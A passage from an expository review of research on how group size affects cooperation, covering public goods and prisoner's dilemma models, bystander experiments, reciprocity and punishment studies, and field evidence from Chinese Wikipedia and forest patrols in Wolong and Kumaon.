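The formulas predict the right directions, but Barcelo and Capraro admit that the predicted magnitudes are poor in at least three of the four cases. More data from large groups wouldn't help, because at an MPCR of 0.5 the predicted contribution never rises above about 37 percent, however large the group. The formulas do worse on the experiment of Wu and colleagues, where even the direction is wrong. At an MPCR of 0.4, they predict a rise from 0 percent in groups of 4 to 19 percent in groups of 40, but people actually gave 68 and 66 percent.

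Barcelo and Capraro suggest letting players make mistakes when they calculate, which would raise the predictions of zero but would also add a parameter. The current lack of parameters is less impressive than it sounds, because even the direction of the predicted group-size effect can change with the theory's definitions. Capraro acknowledged that there are many ways to turn temptation and risk into a probability and picked one that seemed natural. An earlier version of the theory, in *A solution concept for games with altruism and cooperation* (2013), predicted that cooperation in the public goods game would fall with group size at first and rise only once the group was large enough.

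Unlike the models of Fehr and Schmidt or Charness and Rabin, the cooperative equilibrium is a theory of what people believe others will do, so it can be tested by asking people what they expect. For the games of Wu and colleagues with a fixed MPCR, it predicts that the chance of any one member defecting falls from 50 percent in groups of 4 to 4 percent in groups of 40. Participants, however, expected almost the same contribution from the others at both sizes. This doesn't clearly refute the theory, because Barcelo and Capraro interpret the chance only informally, as a first guess, but it is hard to see what else would count as evidence for the prediction.

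### Believing that others will notice

Capraro and Halpern model "translucent" players, who think that if they switch from cooperating to defecting, the others may notice and defect too. Strictly speaking, this belief is false in an anonymous experiment, but Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring it with them from everyday life, where they are used to being found out.

Suppose Marta thinks that each other member will cooperate with probability p, and would notice her defection with probability s. If she defects, she expects to lose s × p × (N − 1) cooperators, each of whom was worth the MPCR to her for every token. She contributes if

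s × p × MPCR × (N − 1) ≥ 1 − MPCR

At an MPCR of 0.5, s × p must be at least 1/3 in a group of 4 but only 1/39 in a group of 40. A slight worry about being noticed is enough in the larger group because many more people might react.

Capraro and Halpern apply the idea to the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where the condition is s × p × b ≥ c. The same reasoning gives the same condition in a group of eleven, because Marta has ten times as many people who might react but each gives her a tenth as much. So this model, like the simple version of Charness and Rabin's, doesn't explain why cooperation fell. It could explain the fall if people felt less visible in larger groups, but then the predicted rise in the public goods game would also be smaller.

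Translucency also doesn't explain schedules. Each row of the table takes the others' average as given, so there is nobody left to influence. A translucent player who cares only about money should therefore write zero in every row, but most people don't. Translucency might explain why ordinary contributions sometimes exceed what a person's schedule and belief imply. Capraro and Halpern mention an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 37 percent of people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice and only 10 percent when they did. To test whether translucency contributes to the effect of group size, experimenters could tell some participants that the others have already chosen and check whether the effect is weaker among them. This needn't change how much those participants expect the others to have given.

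### Feeling less effective

A person may also give up on a large group because their own effort seems too small to matter. This is often correct. For example, if a good requires contributions from a third of the members, and each person contributes with a probability of 50 percent, one person's contribution is less likely to decide the outcome in a larger group.

| Members | Contributors needed | Chance that Marta's contribution decides the outcome | Chance that the group succeeds |
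|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 88% |
| 9 | 3 | 11% | 91% |
| 30 | 10 | 2% | 98% |

As the group grows, Marta's influence shrinks and the group becomes more likely to succeed. But if each person has only a 20 percent chance of contributing, the group's chance of success falls as it grows, from 49 percent to 26 percent and then to 6 percent.

The psychologist Norbert Kerr (1989), in *Illusions of efficacy*, ran four experiments on how people perceive the effects of group size. In the first, participants recognised that they had less influence in larger groups when a good required a minimum number of contributors. In the next two, group size made no difference to a participant's influence, but people still felt more effective in smaller groups. In the last, participants judged the group's chances of success when a third of its members had to contribute. They generally thought that smaller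 groups were more likely to succeed, even under conditions where larger ones were.

Kerr attributed these illusions to experience. One person usually does matter less in a bigger group, and people apply that lesson even where it doesn't hold. If Kerr is right, someone could cooperate less in a large group because they misjudge the effect of their own contribution, even if what they want and what they expect from others stay the same.

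The linear public goods game is a good place to look for such a mistake, because at a fixed MPCR a token gives each other member the same amount whatever the group size. A strong illusion of being less effective in larger groups should make people give less in them from the first decision. Isaac and colleagues, Weimann and colleagues, and Barcelo and Capraro all found that people gave more in larger groups at low or moderate returns, and in Nottingham pairs and groups of eight both started out giving 77 percent. People may well feel less effective in larger groups in these games too, but if they do, something else usually outweighs it.

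The illusion about whole groups has some support in money games. With the group return held fixed, Wu and colleagues found that people contributed less in groups of 20 than in groups of 4, and lower confidence in the group accounted for about a fifth of the drop. However, the MPCR was also five times lower in the groups of 20, so each person really did have less effect on everyone's earnings.

When a public good is provided only if enough people contribute, it is easy to confuse a person's influence with their expectations about others, because a contribution decides the outcome only if exactly one more is needed. An experimenter could separate the two by replacing the other members with computers that contribute at an announced rate, so that participants don't have to guess what other people will do, and by choosing thresholds that make a contribution equally likely to decide the outcome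 at every group size. If participants still gave less in larger groups, and also rated their own contribution as less useful, perceived efficacy would be the natural explanation.

### Leaving it to somebody else

The best-known experiment on group size and helping, Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), used a staged emergency rather than money. Students at New York University each sat alone in a small room and discussed their personal problems over an intercom. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures. When that person's turn came again, the student heard the speech grow louder and more confused, then pleas for help, choking and silence. Every voice except the student's own was a recording. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the others were doing.

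Darley and Latané recorded how quickly each student left the room to get help. In the main comparison, each of 52 women believed either that she alone could hear the seizure or that one or four others could hear it too. The last column shows the chance that somebody helps, calculated with Darley and Latané's formula, which assumes that bystanders act independently.

| Other bystanders | Participants | Sought help before the voice was cut off | Average time | Chance that at least one bystander helps |
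|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 85% |
| 4 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each person was much less likely to help in a larger group, but by the time the voice was cut off, the victim's chances of getting help were about the same at every group size. Help did come later in larger groups. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had gone for help, and nobody in the largest groups had. The samples are small (31 percent is four women out of thirteen), though the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.02).

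Darley and Latané called their explanation diffusion of responsibility. A lone bystander carries the whole duty to help, while several bystanders share the duty and any blame. Darley and Latané added that when people can't see one another, each may assume that somebody is already helping. The experiment can't separate the effect of this belief from that of a weaker sense of duty.

A person who wants the victim helped just as much when others are present could behave in much the same way. In the volunteer's dilemma, a lone bystander always helps. If we choose the cost of helping so that 62 percent help when there are two bystanders, about 21 percent help in equilibrium when there are five, which is not far from four women in thirteen. The rate falls in this model because each bystander counts on the others to help, not because anyone feels less responsible.

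The participants' own accounts don't help much in choosing between these explanations. Those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had made no difference to them. Those who didn't act were far from indifferent, and often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these participants had never decided against helping and were still torn when the experiment ended. In another version, the other bystander was supposedly a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. If people mostly relied on somebody competent to step in, this should have made participants less likely to help, yet all five in that condition went for help. But five people is a very small sample, and fetching the experimenter took no medical skill.

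It is also unclear whether everyone believed the emergency was real. Darley and Latané judged that almost all the students did, based on their nervousness and on remarks overheard through the microphones, and excluded the two who clearly didn't. But when participants were later given a list of thoughts that might have crossed their minds, 20 of 65 ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake." By then the participants all knew it was fake, which may have affected their memories.

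Later research supports the basic laboratory finding better than the story that inspired it. Darley and Latané began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 witnesses had reportedly watched without calling the police. Manning, Levine and Collins reexamined the records in 2007 and found no evidence that 38 people had watched or that every witness had done nothing. Fischer and colleagues pooled about a hundred comparisons in 2011 and found that people helped less often when others were present, though the difference was smaller in dangerous emergencies. Danger may make the need for help clearer or make additional helpers more useful.

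The bystander experiments are much closer to the volunteer's dilemma than to the linear public goods game. One phone call is enough to bring an ambulance, and a second adds nothing. In the linear public goods game, each token helps just as much whatever the others have given, so expecting somebody else to give is no reason to hold back. Diffusion of responsibility could still operate there as a feeling.

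Charness and Rabin offer a hint that responsibility can matter even when beliefs about others don't. In some of their two-person games, one player could give up money to help the other. These potential helpers did so 44 percent of the time when the other player had made no decision, and 36 percent of the time when the other player had first made a choice that benefited the helper. Gratitude should have made the second figure higher. In the second set of games, helpers were told to assume that the other player had made that choice, so they had nothing to predict. Charness and Rabin suggest that people feel less need to be generous when they aren't fully responsible for the outcome. But the two sets of games had different payoffs, and the other player was the person in need, not a second potential helper.

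The volunteer's dilemma would allow a cleaner test. Participants could say in advance, for groups of several sizes, whether they would volunteer if every other member had already declined. The outcome would then depend entirely on them, whatever the group's size. Someone who volunteers less in large groups only because others will probably do it should give the same answer at every size. If people become less willing as the number of others who declined rises, they are treating the duty as shared even though no one else will do it.

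## Repeated play, punishment and reputation

When the same people interact repeatedly, what a person does now can change how the others treat them later. Even an entirely selfish person may then cooperate to keep the others cooperating. This works better in a pair than in a large group, for a reason that doesn't apply when people decide only once.

### Retaliation in a pair and in a crowd

In the N-person prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a cooperator pays 10 cents to create 30 cents, split equally among the other members. If Marta's only partner defects, she can defect in the next round, which costs the partner 30 cents. In a group of eleven with one defector, her defection costs the defector 3 cents and the nine other cooperators 27 cents in total. If members see only how many people cooperated, those nine can't tell her retaliation from free riding, and they may retaliate in turn.

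David Hume argued, for a related reason, that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not. In his account, each of the two neighbours knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, while each of the thousand tries to leave the work to the rest (quoted in Carpenter 2007, *Punishing free-riders*). Hume seems to have been right about pairs, since strategies such as tit for tat often lead to high cooperation in two-person experiments (*Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*).

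In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked whether natural selection would favour reciprocity in larger groups. In their model, members of a large population form groups that play a dilemma repeatedly, with a fixed chance of another round after each one. Some individuals always defect. Reciprocators cooperate in the first round. In later rounds, they cooperate only if at least a certain number of the other members cooperated in the previous round. Strategies that earn more become more common. Boyd and Richerson found that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

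The arithmetic is simplest for the strictest reciprocators, who defect unless every other member cooperated. Suppose they make up a share p of the population and groups form at random. In a group of n, a reciprocator's n − 1 companions are all reciprocators with probability pⁿ⁻¹, and the group then cooperates to the end. In any other group, the reciprocator pays the cost of cooperating once, and everybody defects from the second round on. If cooperating costs c and creates b for the others, and w is the chance of another round, reciprocators earn more than defectors when

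pⁿ⁻¹ × (b − c) × w/(1 − w) > c

The term w/(1 − w) is the expected number of rounds after the first. The table uses Marta's payoffs and w = 0.9, which gives nine further rounds on average.

| Members | Smallest share of reciprocators at which reciprocity pays |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 40 | 93% |

The reciprocators follow the same rule at every group size. Cooperation breaks down more often in larger groups because one defector is enough to end it, and a larger group is more likely to contain a defector.

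More tolerant reciprocators keep cooperating when a few group members defect. A single defector among them collects the benefit every round without any consequence, so defectors can spread. They stop spreading only when they are so common that one more would often push a group past the number of defectors that reciprocators tolerate.

These results depend on the assumptions that individuals cooperate fully or not at all and that they can punish only by defecting. Boyd and Richerson also found that reciprocity can get started in pairs if reciprocators meet each other slightly more often than they would by chance, but in larger groups they must meet much more often than that.

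### Experiments with lasting groups

In Grujić and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs cooperated more than groups of three to five. Cooperation in pairs fell at first and then climbed above 80 percent. People's choices depended on the previous round, but not noticeably on earlier ones. They were similarly willing to reciprocate but differed widely in how readily they cooperated at the start. People seem to share a rule for responding to others that produces more cooperation in pairs.

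*On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) examined whether these three types could survive together in a population where successful strategies spread. With payoffs reasonably close to those in the experiment, they could coexist only in groups of two or three. Yet Gächter and Marino Fages found many conditional cooperators in groups of nine and thirty. One possible reason is that people don't choose strategies as the model assumes, by adopting whatever has been earning more. They may also bring habits from smaller groups.

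A larger group can make cooperation harder in two ways. The temptation to defect may grow, so that only very patient people gain by cooperating. People may also be less sure that everyone else will cooperate, even if the temptation stays the same. Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of this uncertainty.

In their basic game, each player has 10 points, and a cooperator gives up 4 to create 8 for the others to share. Everyone earns 14 if all cooperate, and a lone defector earns 18. If the others then defect for good, the defector gains 4 points once but loses 4 in every later round. So if the others reciprocate, cooperating is worthwhile when the chance of another round is above one half, whatever the group's size. In a public goods game with a fixed group return, by contrast, the gain from defecting rises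 with the number of members, so members of larger groups must be more patient for cooperation to be worthwhile.

Seventy-two people in Düsseldorf each played 21 games in changing groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. They could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and each game ended at a random moment, after 60 seconds on average. The screen showed what share of the group was cooperating, but not which members were.

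Average cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose with experience by 29 percentage points in pairs and by 45 in groups of three, but it didn't rise in larger groups. Groups of four or more hardly ever reached full cooperation. In 2004, Huck and colleagues used the phrase "two are few and four are many" to sum up a similar finding from experiments on competing firms.

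Martinez-Martinez and Normann explain the fall by calculating how confident a player must be that each of the others is a reciprocator. They assume that everybody either always defects, or cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. This gives the inequality above, but p is now a player's belief instead of a share of the population. The second column of the table gives their figures, with every tenth of a second counted as a round. The third repeats the calculation for players who need a full second to react.

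| Members | Belief needed, rounds of 0.1 seconds | Belief needed, rounds of 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 12% | 26% |
| 6 | 28% | 44% |
| 9 | 45% | 60% |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of the group-size effect but not the levels of cooperation. It predicts that a player who thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of reciprocating will cooperate at every size in the second column and at every size except nine in the third, yet real groups of four and six mostly failed to cooperate.

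The theory also assumes that one defector ends all cooperation. In a group of nine, a cooperator facing one defector still earns 13 points, more than the 10 that everyone gets if all defect. In a pair, a cooperator facing a defector earns only 6. Members of a large group therefore have good reason to tolerate a defector or two, and if they did, they wouldn't need to be so confident that everyone else would cooperate.

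Other evidence suggests that uncertainty about the other players matters. Martinez-Martinez and Normann cite a 2024 study by Boczoń and colleagues, which compared groups of two, four and ten and also found less cooperation in larger groups. Coordination improved when the players could communicate. The effect of group size also depends on the payoffs. When a lone defector in Düsseldorf earned 22 points instead of 18, cooperation was lower overall, and the further decline with group size was no longer statistically significant.

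Some players might find it easier to build trust if they could cooperate a little at first. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, replaced the all-or-nothing choice in Boyd and Richerson's model with reciprocity by degrees. In Düsseldorf, another 70 people played with a slider that let them choose any level of cooperation. They cooperated much less than the people who had only two options, and they didn't start low and gradually cooperate more. Cooperation still declined with group size, though less steeply, since it was already low in small groups.

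### Strangers from a fixed population

Larger groups can have an advantage if people keep changing partners. In *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) studied a population of 12 whose members form new, anonymous groups in every round. As in the other games, each cooperator provides a fixed benefit that the other group members share, so each person earns 1 if everybody cooperates, whatever the group size. Defecting always adds the same amount, the temptation, to the defector's earnings.

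Nobody can retaliate against a particular person in this setting, but the population can sustain cooperation with a strategy called a contagious strategy. A player cooperates until they or anyone in their group defects, and from then on defects against everybody. One defection spreads through the population and eventually reaches the person who started it.

Defection comes back to the defector faster in larger groups. Suppose Marta defects in round 1. In groups of six, her five companions also defect from round 2. These six defectors will almost certainly be split between the two groups in that round, so everybody defects from round 3. In pairs, only one other person joins her in round 2. There are at most four defectors in round 3 and eight in round 4, so Marta can keep meeting cooperators for some time. The game may well end before she stops meeting them, because a 75 percent chance of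 another round gives only four rounds on average. Under these conditions, the contagious strategy deters a selfish person in pairs only if the temptation is below 0.40. The limit is 0.53 in groups of three and 0.65 in groups of six.

To test this, Duffy and Xie had people play with robots that followed the contagious strategy, and told them so. The table shows how often the human players cooperated.

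| Members per group | Temptation | Humans among the 12 players | Can the strategy deter defection? | Human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | No | 36% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | 80% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | No | 44% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | Yes | 80% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | Yes | 69% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes | 42% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | Yes | 6% and 10% in two sessions |

When each population had one human and the rest were robots, people cooperated much more in groups of six than in pairs (P = 0.006) or groups of three (P = 0.039). Only 7 to 12 people took part in each of these conditions, but the differences are large. Kindness can't explain them, since robots don't benefit from money. At a temptation of 0.5, people in groups of six also cooperated more as they gained experience, reaching 87 percent in the second half of the session, while people in pairs did not.

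Adding more humans nearly eliminated cooperation, although the payoffs hadn't changed and the contagious strategy would still have deterred a selfish player who expected the others to follow it. Duffy and Xie attribute this to uncertainty about what the other humans would do. But they tested several humans per population only in groups of six, so we can't tell from this experiment whether human players would also cooperate more in larger groups, or whether the uncertainty would reduce their cooperation more as groups grew, as in Düsseldorf.

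The theory doesn't contradict Boyd and Richerson's, because they compared groups whose members already stay together. Here the population stays at 12, so players in larger groups are more likely to meet the same people again, and in a group of 12 they always do.

### When members sometimes can't help

A larger group may also contain more people who are able to contribute. *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) gives the example of a file-sharing network. In each period, some users happen to have a rare file. If one of them shares it, everybody benefits except the sharer, who is worse off in that period. The others see only whether somebody shared. If nobody does, all users stop sharing, either for a while or for good.

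Suppose Marta has the file and keeps it to herself. If another user has it too, that user shares it and nobody notices that she didn't. A larger group is more likely to include such a user, which makes it easier to free ride. But Marta will need files in future, and a larger group is also more likely to include someone who has them, so she has more to lose if sharing stops.

The table shows how the two effects combine when each user has the file 20 percent of the time, sharing costs 1, a file is worth 5 to a user without it, and one failure ends sharing permanently.

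| Users | Chance that nobody else has the file | Chance of another period needed for sharing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | Sharing never pays |
| 3 | 64% | 78% |
| 5 | 41% | 64% |
| 10 | 13% | 75% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 96% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Sharing is easiest to sustain in medium-sized groups. In a pair, the other user so rarely has a file to offer that Marta does better to keep hers. In a group of thirty, she can keep her file and almost never get caught. For some parameter values, though, larger groups always do worse than smaller ones.

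Wang and Zudenkova write that the experiments of Isaac and colleagues are somewhat in line with this result, but the resemblance is loose. Contributions in those experiments did rise and then level off at the lower return, but everybody had tokens in every round. The model fits people who sometimes can't help and then depend on others, and experimenters don't usually set up public goods games that way.

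### Punishing and avoiding individuals

Retaliation no longer hurts the innocent if people can punish a particular free rider. Carpenter tested this in the public goods experiment mentioned earlier, with 735 students in groups of 5 and 10 that changed every round. After seeing each other's contributions, they could assign up to ten points to another member, and each point took away a tenth of that member's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 experimental franc, and ten points cost 30.

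Some students could punish everyone in their group, others could punish half of the group or just one person, and the rest could punish nobody. When students could punish everyone or half of the group, groups of five roughly kept up their initial contributions, while contributions in groups of ten rose to nearly 100 percent. When each student could punish only one other member, contributions were no higher than without punishment. One reason may be that punishing someone alone is expensive. A lone punisher would pay 25 francs to take away nine tenths of somebody's earnings, whereas nine punishers could do it for 1 franc each. Free riders also raised their contributions less in response to punishment when only one person could punish them.

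People in the larger groups each spent less on punishment, even after Carpenter accounted for how much free riding they saw. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané described. But a free rider in a larger group faces more potential punishers. According to separate regressions for each condition, someone who contributed nothing and whom everyone else in the group could punish received about 4.3 punishment points in a group of five and 7.6 in a group of ten when the MPCR was 0.375. When the MPCR was 0.75, they received about 5.3 and 7.3.

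The design favored the larger groups, though. With a fixed MPCR, members of larger groups earn more, so a punishment point that takes a tenth of their earnings takes more money from them at the same cost to the punisher. Suppose the MPCR is 0.375 and everyone but one free rider contributes all 20 francs. The free rider earns 50 francs in a group of five and 87.5 in a group of ten, so one point takes away 5 francs in the smaller group and almost 9 in the larger one. Duffy and Xie mention an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which punishment worked in groups of 40 when the MPCR was the same as in groups of 4, but not when the group return was the same. Wu and colleagues also kept the group return fixed, and their results left it unclear whether punishment and reputation work less well in larger groups.

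Both methods depend on people knowing who did what. Monitoring everyone takes more effort as a group grows, but Carpenter's results suggest that people don't have to monitor everyone, since contributions stayed high when each person could watch and punish only half of the others. In a group of ten, half is only about five people, but in the garden club Marta would have to watch about twenty.

### One reciprocal rule or several strategies

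Carpenter had simulated players with fixed rules to predict what would happen in his experiment. Some always contributed, some never did, and others free rode or punished once the share of free riders in their group reached a certain level. None of the rules changed with group size, yet the simulations produced the main patterns that later appeared among the students, including contributions at least as high in large groups as in small ones. Players who keep one rule can therefore produce realistic effects of group size, although the students, unlike the simulated players, punished less when more people could punish.

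However, a fixed rule of reciprocity can't explain everything. A pure reciprocator would cooperate as long as everybody else did, whatever the group size. In Duffy and Xie's experiment with one human in each population of robots, players who had not yet seen a defection cooperated 86 percent of the time in groups of six but only 57 percent of the time in pairs, with the same temptation payoff. They knew exactly how the robots would respond, so different expectations about their partners can't be the reason. Players had less to lose by defecting in pairs, and many seem to have taken this into account.

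The opening moves in Düsseldorf suggest the same thing. Before seeing what their group would do, people were about 4 percentage points less likely to cooperate for each additional member, or 28 points less likely in groups of nine than in pairs. Over whole games, the drop was about 33 points. If people had simply cooperated first and then copied the others, their opening moves would not have differed by group size. But they had often seen large groups fail in earlier games, so they may have learned to open differently. The first game of each session would be the best test, but only six of the 72 people began in a pair.

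The evidence favours something between the two possibilities. People seem to reciprocate in much the same way in groups of different sizes, and this alone makes cooperation more fragile in larger groups that have no means of singling out free riders. But people also consider what they expect from the others and what they stand to lose, and both change with group size. Their full strategy for a repeated game, including the opening move, therefore depends on group size, even if they reach it by the same reasoning in a pair and in a group of nine.

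## Evidence from outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know exactly how much they will gain by cooperating, and they often choose which groups to join. If a large group does better than a small one, its size may be the reason, or it may have grown because it was already doing well. Researchers therefore look for cases where someone other than the members set the group's size.

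### The block on Chinese Wikipedia

In October 2005, the Chinese government blocked access to Wikipedia from the mainland for the third time, and the block lasted about a year. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit the Chinese edition, but they had lost many of their readers and fellow editors. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) reports that the remaining editors' contributions fell by 42.8 percent on average after the block began.

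If editors wrote only to improve the encyclopedia for their own use, they should have written more when others stopped, just as the gardeners described earlier weed for longer when the others weed less. Zhang and Zhu explain the fall in contributions by social benefits. They argue that people get more satisfaction from contributing when the group is larger, so contributing became less rewarding when the group shrank.

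The season doesn't explain the drop in contributions. In the same weeks of 2004, the 456 editors then active contributed about as much after the middle of October as before. Zhang and Zhu also checked 2003, but with only 43 editors the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. Editors also tend to write less the longer they have been on the site, which the regressions account for. In an appendix, Zhang and Zhu tested several other explanations. The table shows the change in contributions under each test, from regressions comparing each editor's output before and after the block.

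| Possible explanation | What Zhang and Zhu did | Change in contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Editors lost interest in contentious subjects | Counted only articles in other categories | −41% |
| Some editors had been writing to advertise or to indoctrinate | Left out banned accounts | −42% |
| There were fewer new articles to revise | Counted only articles created before the block | −48% |
| Some "remaining" editors were really on the mainland and using proxy servers | Left out the most active editors and those who wrote about information technology | −40% |

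Contributions fell more among editors who had written more on user pages and talk pages, where editors introduce themselves and hold discussions, and among those who had disclosed more about themselves. According to the regression estimates, contributions fell after the block by 38 percent for an editor who had disclosed nothing and by 66 percent for one who had given a real name, a location, contact details and a link to a talk page.

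These differences fit the idea of social benefits, but they may not explain the whole fall. In the version without banned accounts, editors who had written nothing on user and talk pages are still estimated to have cut back by about 20 percent. These editors may care about readers without wanting to talk to anybody, or they may have been reacting to something else about the block.

### Readers, collaborators and the block itself

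The block took away both readers and fellow editors, so it is hard to say which loss mattered. Zhu mentions both in CBS News' *How Chinese Wikipedia Proved that Benefits, Not Size, Matter*. Editors may enjoy dealing with other editors, and may find their work more meaningful when more people can read it. Their positions within the network of editors may also matter. *Network Positions and Contributions to Online Public Goods* (Zhang and Wang, 2012) used a natural experiment on the same site to study changes in these positions. An editor who connected two groups of collaborators loses that role if one group disappears, however many readers remain.

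The block was also a political event. Google searches for "Chinese Wikipedia" jumped when it began, and the news itself may have discouraged some editors.

The best evidence on this comes from comparing editors who used simplified characters, standard on the mainland, with editors who used traditional characters, standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Both groups worked on the same site and could read the same news, but contributions fell by about 44 percent among users of simplified characters and only about 13 percent among users of traditional characters. A general disruption of the site should have affected the two groups more equally.

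Zhang and Zhu take this as a sign that ties to the mainland mattered, and it probably is. But users of simplified characters likely had both more mainland readers and more mainland collaborators, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of readers from that of collaborators. Users of traditional characters also contributed much less before the block, and the block couldn't reduce their contributions in weeks when they would have written nothing anyway.

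If only the audience shrank, the change would resemble a public goods game in which the group gets smaller while the MPCR stays the same, because an article would be worth as much to its writer as before but help fewer people. Several laboratory experiments with a low MPCR also found that people gave less in smaller groups. An editor could write less for a smaller audience while following the same rule throughout, such as writing more when more people will benefit.

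Conditional cooperation could produce the same result if editors respond to the total that the others write. When half of the editors disappear, that total drops at once, while the average per editor can stay the same until someone writes less. Zhang and Zhu studied what editors wrote but not what they expected of each other, so they couldn't tell whether the editors changed their strategy.

The study follows the same people in a larger group and then in a smaller one, which is rare outside the laboratory. But group size changed in the same direction for everyone, as in Pereda's experiment, and the average doesn't show how many of the 1,707 editors cut back.

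### Larger forums and more replies

*Forum Size and Content Contribution per Person* describes a field experiment that compared forums of different sizes in a large online course. People in larger forums posted more each. They asked for help about as often as people in smaller forums, but they wrote many more replies and other conversational posts.

Students in forums of different sizes could easily act differently while following the same rule. Suppose every student asks one question a week and answers one in twenty of the others' questions. Each student would answer 2 questions a week in a forum of 41 people and 10 in a forum of 201. An observer who counted posts would find the students far more helpful in the larger forum, although they were no more likely to answer any given question.

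The experiment also gives some reason to think that interaction matters more than audience, at least in a forum. In a larger forum, people have more posts to respond to, and each question has more potential readers. People wrote more responses but didn't ask more questions. Most of the increase came from a subset of socially responsive people, so the average again hides a good deal of variation.

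### Guarding the forest in Wolong

Extra users barely reduce what the forum and the encyclopedia offer to others, but a tree that one person cuts down in a forest is lost to everyone else. In *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) studied households that guard forest in the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, home to about 4,900 people and about a tenth of the world's wild giant pandas.

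In 2001, the reserve began paying households to watch for illegal logging. Its administrators had first wanted to give each household its own piece of forest, but marking so many boundaries proved too difficult. Instead, they divided the forest along rivers, ridges and valleys, and assigned each parcel to a group of 1 to 16 households. Households couldn't choose their parcel or group. If the administrators found illegal logging in a parcel and the group hadn't reported the loggers, they cut every household's payment by the same amount. A household could therefore benefit from its neighbours' patrols without patrolling itself.

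Yang and colleagues asked 156 households how much time they had spent on patrol in 2007. After allowing for other differences, such as income and distance from the road, households in groups of eight or nine patrolled for about 9.2 days a year, more than those in smaller or larger groups.

Forest cover followed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues compared satellite maps of 151 parcels from 2001 and 2007 and found that cover grew most, by 15.8 percentage points, in parcels guarded by nine households. According to their regression, the gain would be about 10 points for either a single household or a group of 16.

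The evidence for this peak is stronger for effort than for forest outcomes. In the forest regression, the two group-size terms are only just significant at the 5 percent level. Yang and colleagues also left out one parcel that did much worse than the regression predicted. They had a good reason, because people were converting land there for tourism. But nine households guarded that parcel, and the curve peaks at nine, so including it would probably have lowered the peak. Few groups were very large, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they dropped the parcels with 15 and 16 households.

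The measure of effort included the journey to the parcel and back. The administrators gave more distant parcels to larger groups, so part of the extra effort in those groups may have been walking. Yang and colleagues reply that effort was linearly related to distance, which couldn't produce a peak in effort as group size increased. That is right if distance also rose steadily with group size. But if distance rose quickly among the small groups and then levelled off, travel could explain some of the rise in effort, though not the extra trees.

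Days on patrol may not fully measure a household's contribution, either. Households with a local leader among their members or close relatives spent 54 percent fewer days on patrol than the others. Yang and colleagues think that these families patrolled less because their reputation kept loggers away, not because their privilege let them shirk. They point out that the staff who dealt with illegal logging came from outside the reserve, and that they knew of no case in which staff had ignored it.

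### Free riding and enforcement

Yang and colleagues propose that group size has two opposing effects. Households in larger groups are more tempted to leave the patrols to others. But larger groups are also more likely to have penalties for members who don't turn up, such as a smaller share of the payment or a public scolding, and penalties reduce free riding. The researchers suggest that people in a larger group worry about damaging relations with more neighbours, which makes it easier to get members to do their share.

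They tested this with survey data for 2009 from 113 households in groups of two or more. They counted a household as a free rider if it took the payment but reported doing no patrols. Free riding and penalties were both more common in larger groups, and households free rode less where there were penalties. These three links in their argument were all significant at the 1 percent level.

Yang and colleagues report that one more household raised the probability of free riding by 15 percent and strengthened enforcement by 10 percent, and that strong enforcement reduced free riding by 52 percent. These percentages are their model's coefficients (0.146, 0.103 and −0.522) multiplied by 100. Because the outcomes are yes-or-no, the coefficients measure changes in an underlying tendency, not in a probability, so the percentages indicate the direction of each effect more reliably than its size.

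According to the coefficients, one more household directly adds 0.146 to the tendency to free ride and subtracts about 0.054 (0.103 × 0.522) by strengthening enforcement, so enforcement cancels a little over a third of the direct effect. Because the model treats both effects as constant, this fraction is the same at every group size, and free riding always increases as the group grows.

Two forces of this kind can't produce a peak at eight or nine households. A peak would require enforcement to be stronger than temptation in small groups and weaker in large ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the balance may shift in this way, but their model doesn't test it. If free riding did rise throughout, effort must have increased up to eight or nine households because the households that took part each worked more days, which the two forces don't explain.

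The link between group size and enforcement partly agrees with Carpenter's experiment, where free riders also received more punishment in larger groups.

### Paying for a guard

A group can also hire someone to keep watch. In *Group Size and Collective Action*, Agrawal and Goyal (2001) studied village forest councils in the Kumaon Himalaya in northern India, which pay guards to protect their forests. Medium-sized groups were more successful at this than small or large ones.

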